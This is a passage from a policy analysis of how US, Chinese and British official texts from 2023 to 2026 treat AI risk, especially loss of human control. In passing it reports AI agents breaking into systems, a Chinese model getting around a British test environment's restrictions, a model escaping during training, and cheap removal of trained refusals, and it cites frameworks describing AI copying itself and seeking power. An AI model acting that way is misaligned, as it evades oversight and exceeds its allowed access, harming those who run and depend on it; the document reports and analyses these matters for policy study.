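The text is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its central term is "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it much easier for non-experts to design, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
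- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" by deceiving people or concealing what is going on

The third example in Biden's definition comes closest to describing loss of control, but it is ambiguous. It would cover a model that deceived its own developers, but it might also cover one that helped a criminal hide from the police. The definition does not use the words "catastrophic" or "extinction", and it sets no minimum number of deaths.

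A model also met the definition if someone could easily modify it to do these things. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can often train the refusals away for a few hundred dollars, as Paul Scharre explained in notes for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank.

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industry, to make developers tell the government about their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of their safety tests. Until officials wrote detailed guidance, those results had to cover biological weapons, software flaws and the possibility that a model could copy itself.

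These duties applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which no publicly known model had reached in 2023. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second also had to report them. A cluster running at that speed would reach the general threshold in about 12 days.

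The reporting rules in Biden's executive order did not let officials block a model's release, so a company could report honestly and still release a dangerous model. Extreme dangers were also a small part of the very long order. In its opening paragraph, Biden wrote of AI's "promise and peril" and listed fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation before risks to national security. People who opposed the order as overregulation often did so because of its rules on discrimination or consumer protection, and did not particularly object to testing models for bioweapons risks.

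### The revocation and Vance's speech

The reporting duties ended when Trump revoked Biden's order. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which set the goal of "global AI dominance" and told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. Later, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". He did not replace it with another system for reviewing new models for more than 16 months.

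Vice President JD Vance explained the new priorities at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also suspected that large companies ask for safety rules to hold back smaller competitors, much as Andrew Ng had alleged in 2023.

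Vance added that not every safety concern should be dismissed. He was arguing about which goal should come first, and his argument does not depend on the dangers being imaginary. The speech did not create any policy, but the documents that followed were broadly consistent with it.

### The institute loses the word "safety"

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security".

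The renamed center kept much of its predecessor's work. Its new instructions were to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign AI systems and resist what Lutnick saw as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

NIST had already made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out two weaknesses in those agreements: they did not require anyone to publish the test results, and they did not include every frontier developer.

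The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that testers can measure directly, such as whether a model helps a novice with a dangerous chemical. Testers cannot demonstrate in advance that people will permanently lose control of AI. They can still test for warning signs such as deception, and the word alone would not have ruled out such tests by the center.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published *Winning the Race*, usually called the AI Action Plan, in July 2025. Most of it is about building AI faster than China, but it also warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, naming cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier models for these risks, which were the first two of the three examples in Biden's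 2023 executive order.

The third example, the evasion of human control, is missing from that list, but a related idea appears elsewhere in the plan. Officials called for research on "control" and on interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers, because developers often can't explain or predict what their systems do. That makes the systems hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. Generals who dismiss the idea of an AI takeover still want dependable weapons, and the same research could help people who take the idea seriously.

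The plan gave some present harms less weight than extreme ones. It directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. Critics of the open letters had feared that talk of catastrophe would push present harms off the agenda, but here an administration with little interest in talk of extinction removed some of them for its own political reasons.

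### The campaign against state laws

Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to attach a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it, as Common Dreams reports. That December, Trump issued Executive Order 14365. He argued that companies need a single "minimally burdensome" national framework, because complying with 50 sets of rules would slow them down and endanger America's lead. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most onerous. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money.

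The order could not repeal state laws; only Congress or the courts could override them. Trump singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, and catastrophic risk was not his main complaint. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit against the Colorado law brought by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The argument against having 50 state sets of rules is somewhat persuasive for discrimination law, but less so for extreme risks, because New York and California now define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. Striking down both states' laws would also have left no equivalent federal duties, because Trump had ended the reporting that Biden required.

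Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 that would have set up a federal framework and temporarily suspended some state laws. The Congressional Research Service mentions a draft from the same year, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with provisions on transparency, risk assessment and security testing. Supporters of state laws could reasonably accept this exchange if the federal duties were as strong as the ones they replaced.

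### The order of June 2026

The administration then resumed reviewing AI models before their release because some were very good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Scribner (2026) reports in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* that the Pentagon had also labelled the company a supply-chain risk and stalled the release of its Mythos model.

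On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. He again attacked "overly burdensome regulation" but acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". Officials had 60 days to set up a review that works as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, uses classified tests to measure how good models are at hacking. It decides what level of ability makes one a "covered frontier model".
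2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of important infrastructure can repair weaknesses early.

The developer's steps are all voluntary, and Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), a May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14 days.

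| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Term for the models | "Dual-use foundation model" | "Covered frontier model" |
| Abilities that count | Help with weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyber capabilities |
| Threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> operations until officials set another | A classified level that the NSA decides |
| What developers do | Must report plans and test results | May offer access for up to 30 days |

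The newer threshold has the clear advantage of depending directly on what a model can do. But it is secret, so developers cannot know it without asking, whereas they can calculate the number of operations they use. Outsiders also cannot check whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly.

The narrower scope is harder to defend, because a model that gave excellent help with a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although the Action Plan had named both dangers a year earlier. NIST's center could still test such a model under a separate agreement. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation", which understates the testing that NIST's center already did.

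The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary review could miss dangers if large developers decline to take part, officials define the covered models narrowly, or 30 days is too short. Storing details of powerful models and software flaws in federal systems would also give hackers a reason to attack those systems. The service identifies a broader shift from "safety", such as making AI follow human values, to "security", such as protecting AI from attackers.

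The order's section on crime illustrates that shift. Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. This instruction applies easily to a criminal who directs an AI agent, but it is hard to apply to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents, whose individual steps nobody directed. The main federal law on hacking generally requires intent, and prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI had intended the break-ins.

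Trump did address human control in another document that week, a national security memorandum of 5 June. It required officials to ensure that the AI they adopt for national security is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement protects the government as a customer but places no duty on a company whose model escapes during training.

### What Trump said in September

Trump's speeches went further than his written policy. In mid-September, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower AI development. Trump replied on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Scribner quotes him as adding "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, argued that Altman and Amodei could control the pace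 themselves without a regulatory framework.

Competition with China is the administration's best argument against slowing down alone. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones continued, the United States might lose its lead without making anyone safer. The argument is weaker against limits that both countries accept, and weaker still against a short review before release, which Trump had introduced in June. Sacks's suggestion has a similar problem, since a company that slows down alone can lose its lead to a rival.

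Trump also wrote that China was the only one happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, but China's foreign ministry criticised the calls for a slowdown the same day.

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council a year earlier that the UN would not dictate American policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, and had rejected global governance of AI again in New Delhi in February 2026. Trump said he would not stifle AI, which he called "bigger than the industrial revolution", but that the Justice Department would watch it closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

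Trump then mocked the warning about extinction. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) quotes him as saying that people who once predicted death from global warming within 12 years now say "AI is going to kill us all". The comparison is poor because the 2018 UN climate report he had in mind was about the danger of passing 1.5 degrees of warming, and the people warning about AI that month included the heads of the companies building it. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that Amodei and Altman were on their way to the UN to ask for the oversight Trump had just rejected.

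### AI becomes "super intelligence"

A week later, on 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed a separate accord after a White House summit the same day. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

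The new name covers the same systems as the old one. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which Biden also used in 2023. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A spam filter therefore counts as "super intelligence" in federal documents, although researchers mean something very different by the term.

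Statutes still use the term "artificial intelligence", and agencies do not have to rewrite old regulations or contracts. But the new usage makes it harder to discuss the danger in official language. If the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence were read with the federal definition, it would ban software that people have used for decades. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of the new term. That definition could remove the confusion or make it permanent.

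Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still used the old name in December, even though Trump has called people who don't use the new one "the enemy". On 4 December he defended the new name again but added that AI might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be "a little bit careful with that". The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported that in November, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump had said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails".

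### A change of belief or of vocabulary

Federal policy on AI risk has changed in substance as well as vocabulary since 2023. Testing for cyberattack and weapons dangers has largely continued at NIST, under a name that omits "safety". Trump abolished companies' duty to report to the government, and later replaced it with an invitation to report that covers only cyber capabilities. In 2023, a model's ability to evade human control was a reason for the government to question any large developer, but by June 2026 the government mainly wanted controllability in the AI it used itself.

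Officials' beliefs are harder to establish. The administration has taken dangers seriously once someone could demonstrate them, and the June order followed the arrival of models with strong hacking skills. This record is consistent with officials believing that loss of control is unlikely, or that nobody has yet shown how to regulate it without losing to China.

Trump's remarks on the dangers of AI have been inconsistent. At the UN in September 2025, he said that AI could be dangerous and promised an AI system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons, according to Foreign Policy Blogs (2025). A year later he ridiculed people who feared that AI would kill everyone, but within three months he recommended some caution.

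Trump has been more consistent about who should decide on limits to AI. He has opposed limits set by the UN, individual states or a licensing system, while claiming wide power over AI companies for himself. His administration's June 2026 order ruled out compulsory approval of new models, but by July the administration had made Anthropic suspend access to one.

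## Chinese official texts and agreements between China and the United States

In September 2024 a Chinese government committee published a warning that AI might one day compete with humans for control. In November 2026 an essayist in the Communist Party's main theory journal wrote that AI could threaten human survival. No American presidential order on AI goes that far. But the weight of a statement in a Chinese document depends on who issued it, so a mild statement can carry more weight than a strong one.

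### How to read the documents

| Kind of text | Who issues it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Party resolution | The Communist Party's Central Committee | Sets the agenda for the government and legislature, often for years |
| Leader's speech | Xi Jinping | Supplies phrases that officials repeat and try to put into practice |
| Ministry framework | A regulator, or a committee working under one | Shows how regulators see a problem; usually not binding |
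| Technical standard | Standards committees | Gives companies tests and procedures, some of them compulsory |
| Theory journal essay | Party writers and editors | Explains and defends the Party's position, with no legal force |

This ranking reflects political authority rather than legal force. A Party resolution imposes no fines itself, but companies must obey the laws and regulations that officials later write to carry it out. The highest-ranking texts also tend to be the vaguest because they cover all of national policy, so detailed accounts of how AI might escape control appear in lower-ranking texts.

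The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which makes translation difficult. The English title of China's main document on AI risk is *AI Safety Governance Framework*, but it comes from a cybersecurity committee, and the Chinese names of both the document and the committee contain *anquan*. The Congressional Research Service describes an American shift from "safety" to "security" that would be hard to express in Chinese.

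*Shikong* (失控) is the usual term for "loss of control". It can also describe a skidding car or an unruly crowd, so readers have to infer from context who has lost control of what. Chinese officials have long used its opposite, *kekong* (可控), "controllable", in technology policy, often for equipment that does not leave China dependent on foreign suppliers. A call for "controllable" AI may therefore have nothing to do with AI escaping human control.

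### From the 2023 initiative to faster legislation

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. The initiative's passage on testing and explainability includes a request that research organisations "ensure that AI always remains under human control", a phrase Chinese leaders have repeated since. The initiative also opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", the terms Chinese diplomats usually use for American alliances and export controls.

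The highest-ranking text is the resolution that the Central Committee adopted at its third plenum (full meeting) in July 2024. Among more than 300 reforms, the Party promised to set up a system for supervising AI safety. The promise takes up half a sentence on cybersecurity, in a passage that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. The leaders did not specify which danger they meant. The Economist reported that a study guide for Party officials contained a stronger instruction, to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety".

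The first version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* followed two months later, written under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), it was the first Chinese safety framework with an explicit scenario of future loss of control. The Chinese text says it cannot be ruled out that AI will obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The committee's English version is less cautious, stating that "there is a risk" of this. In both versions, the scenario comes at the end of a long list of more ordinary risks.

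In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that AI brought risks and challenges the world had not faced before. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Most of his speech was about making China self-reliant in chips and software. The government's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which followed in July, has 13 points, mainly on infrastructure, data, industry and help for developing countries. Its point on safety proposes risk assessments and sharing information about threats, but does not mention loss of control.

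The second version of the framework, from September 2025, was more specific. It now described a scenario in which AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquires resources and seeks power, and it added "preventing loss of control" to its principles. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development. The idea that AI might threaten human survival therefore appeared on a Chinese government website before it appeared in the theory journal. A further version seems to have followed, since *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) mentions a framework that warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI.

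Regulators have started turning these ideas into requirements. Joint guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and list "operational loss of control" as a risk. They also say users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines address a much narrower problem than the framework's scenario, and one that is much easier for engineers to act on.

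China has no comprehensive AI law. The government planned one in 2023 and 2024 but left it out of its plans for 2025. On 3 November 2026, the national economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. Lawmakers' decision on whether to include or define loss of control will be better evidence of official priorities than another speech.

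### The essay in *Qiushi*

*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan 青原, 2026) is an essay on the difficulties of governing AI internationally. It appeared in the 16 November 2026 issue of *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the theory journal of the Central Committee. Qing Yuan is probably a pen name, and the author has no stated title or institution.

One sentence attracted nearly all the attention abroad. Its three claims become progressively more serious and less certain. Qing Yuan states as fact that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints. In an "intelligence explosion", Qing Yuan continues, AI "may" then develop goals that differ from what people expect, and major risks that threaten human survival "could even" appear. Qing Yuan does not name the models, so readers cannot tell whether the sentence refers to OpenAI's agents, a Chinese system or both. The Straits Times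 notes that in August a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

The sentence about the threat to human survival comes at the end of a paragraph on dangers that cross borders. Qing Yuan first describes forged recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and military algorithms that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan then concludes that no country can handle such risks alone. The threat to human survival is therefore the most extreme example in an argument for international cooperation.

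The rest of the essay makes more familiar complaints. Qing Yuan writes that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. He or she also argues that "certain countries" have destroyed the trust needed for joint risk assessment and limits on military AI by repeatedly imposing export controls and forming small clubs outside the UN. The essay uses the same word, *anquan*, for the risk to human survival and for the national security that these countries supposedly use as a pretext.

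The essay's proposals are weaker than its warnings. The author wants AI kept under human control and calls for red lines that nobody may cross, but proposes no specific ones. The essay also does not propose slowing AI development. It recommends that governments start with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. That may be realistic diplomacy, but it postpones dealing with the danger that the author finds most alarming.

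### How much authority the essay has

According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same post includes a caution that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

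The caution is sensible because Xi has not publicly said that AI threatens human survival, and a named leader's article in *Qiushi* would count for far more than one by an unknown author. But editors at a Party journal do not print a claim like this by accident. 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), posted on the journal's website 11 days later, repeats the sentence word for word. The post is an extract from the first part of the essay and omits the complaints about export controls, so the warning takes up a larger share of it. One can conclude at least that Party writers may now discuss the subject openly.

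The translation "intelligence explosion" is also open to some doubt. The essay uses *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), and jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take this to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The more usual translation of I. J. Good's term uses *baozha* (爆炸), the ordinary word for an explosion. If Qing Yuan meant only a period of very fast progress, the essay says less about AI improving itself than the English translation suggests. The words about human survival are unambiguous either way.

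### What the two governments have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included the point in its own published account, but they did not sign a joint document. The understanding covers only the decision itself, so an AI system could still analyse radar data and give a president a false warning of incoming missiles.

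Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced two more agreements on AI. They make up the seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The two sides set up an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The ministry did not define an incident or say that either government must report one.

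Both governments announced the channel but differed over what to call the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list still has "AI". China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's term but did not adopt it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

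The gap between the American and Chinese accounts was wider after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had also agreed on military AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither agreement. It attributes to Xi alone the statement that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Elsewhere it reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so it does distinguish joint decisions from one leader's proposals.

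| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use them | The same |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Agreed, according to Trump | Not mentioned |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |
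| AI always under human control, November 2026 | Not mentioned by Trump or Bessent in their remarks on the deal | Xi proposes it |

In one interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first wording would rule out a drone that picks its own target, but the second might allow one as long as a person had ordered the operation. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

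Both governments' records include the narrow nuclear understanding, but only the American side has reported the broad one from Shenzhen. China's silence does not prove that Bessent invented it, since Chinese officials may have accepted the idea in conversation but preferred not to be held to it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they could put an understanding in writing.

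### Concern or positioning

The main reason to think the Chinese warnings are sincere is how they developed. In 2024, Chinese officials described AI seeking power, two years before the September 2026 warnings from American company heads made the subject urgent for diplomats. Each framework described the scenario in more detail than the last, and the frameworks are working documents for regulators and engineers, which makes them a poor place for propaganda aimed at foreigners. Prominent Chinese scientists have also signed joint warnings with Western colleagues. The Party has its own reasons to dislike anything it cannot control. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six risks from AI in September 2026, including a threat to the political regime.

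That last point also supports the more sceptical reading, since a minister who worries about the regime may be thinking of dissidents who use chatbots. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Chinese leaders fear people using AI to tear society apart more than they fear rogue machines.

Sceptics can also point to how China responds to the warnings. Thorbecke reports that when Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower development, Chinese officials dismissed some of the alarm as "fearmongering" and saw it as an attempt to hold their country back. Chinese companies are pursuing the process that worries the framework's drafters. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The remedies that Chinese diplomats propose, a bigger role for the UN and an end to export controls, would benefit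 China even if AI were harmless. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi could appear as the responsible partner while Trump again rejected international rules, a contrast Euronews drew in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The *Qiushi* essay came out three days before that meeting, on the day the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. The date adds little evidence of positioning, because *Qiushi* appears twice a month on fixed dates and the issue must have been ready before the rules came out. The editors may still have chosen the subject with the summit in mind.

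A government can reject a slowdown and still fear the technology, if it fears losing the race more. American officials make the same argument as Chinese officials, with the countries reversed. Bessent said that keeping ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, two months after Chen had called American models a serious risk to China's infrastructure. The framework's scenario is good evidence that some Chinese regulators take loss of control seriously, because they had little to gain abroad by writing it. The evidence about Xi and the rest of the leadership is weaker, because "always under human control" has been a stock phrase since 2023 and none of the published Chinese texts limits how powerful a model a company may train.

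## Official texts that leave the risk out, and the case for doing so

Chinese regulators' scenario of AI seeking power is unusual, because most official documents about AI do not discuss that danger. The best count is from the United States, where *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents dated between January 2020 and January 2026, including bills that had not become law. Only 38 of them (6%) mention the risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, and ten of those cover it in detail.

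### What federal documents mention

The documents come from the AGORA database. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each one for the same 24 risks that the Delphi panel of experts rated in 2025. It recorded whether the document omitted each risk, mentioned it briefly, or set out specific measures against it, usually in at least a paragraph. This is better than a keyword search because a document could count without using the researchers' terms.

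| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Unreliable or incapable systems | 261 (38%) | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| Discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
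| Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 |

At least 523 of the 684 documents mention neither dangerous capabilities nor AI pursuing its own goals. The Delphi panel thought dangerous capabilities were the most likely of the 24 risks to cause a catastrophe, but only 6% of the documents contain detailed measures against them.

The documents mention some present harms just as rarely. As many mention environmental harm as mention AI pursuing its own goals, and slightly fewer mention inequality. These numbers give little support to the fear that talk of catastrophe has pushed present harms off the federal agenda. Lawmakers and agencies wrote most often about problems they already had ways of regulating, such as insecure or unreliable software. Hung and colleagues suggest that harms get the least coverage when they are complex or indirect, or when nobody is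 clearly responsible for them.

The count has several weaknesses. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers chose the language model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. MIT, which runs the mapping project, found that the model tends to record coverage where there is none, so the true figure for AI pursuing its own goals may be below 38. The appendix to the federal study also swaps the definitions of fraud and weapons. If the model used those definitions, the count for weapons would be 160 instead of 112.

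The count also gives every document the same weight, so a section of a law on flood forecasting counts as much as a presidential order. None of its 24 categories is extinction, and it stops before the AI agents' break-ins of 2026. Hung and colleagues also warn that a general law may still cover a risk that documents about AI leave out. For example, making a biological weapon is a crime whether or not someone used a chatbot to do it.

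No comparable count seems to exist for other countries. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) draws on speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, but it is about AI and work. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) proposes scoring countries' policies partly by whether they address technical, ethical, societal and governance risks. Its examples of societal risks include job losses and the erosion of trust, so a country could probably score well on societal risks without mentioning catastrophe.

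*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examines the public debate in Sweden through opinion pieces that researchers read and classified by hand. Academics led the debate more than politicians did. Short-term risks became more prominent after the release of ChatGPT, while long-term risks received little attention. If that lack of attention is typical of countries without a large AI industry, many governments may have left out catastrophic risk because few people at home were asking about it.

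### Why counting words can mislead

Japan's AI law of 2025 mainly promotes AI research and use. Its examples of what could go wrong are crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and it sets no penalties for companies.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, focuses on "high-impact" uses of AI that could endanger people's lives or basic rights, such as those in health care and energy supply. It also requires developers of models above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to monitor safety incidents. The Act describes these duties in terms of general safety, but a developer could hardly meet them without considering whether its model might escape human control.

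India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control as one of six categories of risk. A search for the phrase would make India look more concerned than South Korea, but the Indian guidelines are voluntary, while the South Korean text imposes obligations on developers. The Indian guidelines also use "systemic risks" to mean disruptions to the supply of AI, such as those caused by market concentration. This differs from how the EU and the International AI Safety Report use the term.

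The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* of July 2024 lists reducing risks as one of five areas for action, alongside using AI's benefits, building skills and infrastructure, attracting investment, and cooperation. Governments write most national strategies for similar purposes, so a strategy may omit catastrophic risk because the subject is outside its purpose, as it would be for a plan for universities.

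### Britain, from 2021 to 2026

Britain's government raised the danger unusually early, when ministers said in the *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 that they took seriously the "long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". *Why do governments refer to existential risks*, a question on an online forum, describes the strategy as the first case its poster had seen of a government treating the control of AI as a matter of global security. The statement committed ministers to little beyond assessing the risk.

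A March 2023 white paper on regulation gave existential risks from artificial general intelligence as an example of high-impact, low-probability risks. Ministers wanted a central team to monitor such risks, but left regulation to existing agencies and proposed no new law.

That October, just before the Bletchley summit, the Government Office for Science published *Future Risks of Frontier AI*. Officials concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems that were misaligned or badly controlled. They added that many experts thought this very unlikely and saw few plausible ways for it to happen. Their assessment was more careful than most of the public statements, and it was probably the high point of concern about existential risk in British official writing.

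In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The new name therefore signalled less work on some present harms, but the institute continued to study loss of control. The House of Lords Library cites the institute's December 2025 report, which found improvement in some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control.

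The promised law has not followed. In July 2024 a new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models", as ThePrint reported. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, set out the government's plans for legislation and did not mention an AI bill, according to DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). When an MP asked in the Commons a week later where the bill was, the reply was that the government had delivered 75% of its plan for AI opportunities, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*.

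After the summer's incidents, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer she quotes, thought Narayan overstated the law. A developer that copies books without permission risks a civil lawsuit, but one that buys licences may train whatever it likes, because copyright law protects writers and does not regulate how safe a model is.

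On 12 October 2026 the British government announced measures against AI risks. Narayan told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that Britain must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "act beyond their instructions". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) names "AI loss of control risk", which it explains as autonomous systems evading human oversight. The context is the protection of hospitals and utilities, which ministers hoped to strengthen through a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament.

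Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment to that bill, tabled on 19 October, as a way to learn from AI-related cyber incidents and prevent more of them. But Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would let the government inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The power's reach will depend on detailed rules that ministers have yet to write.

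The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, wanted much more. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, points out that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI and lists ten gaps. The government has not defined how much risk is acceptable, has no legal right to examine a model before release, and cannot stop a company from deploying one. The institute's testing depends on companies' goodwill.

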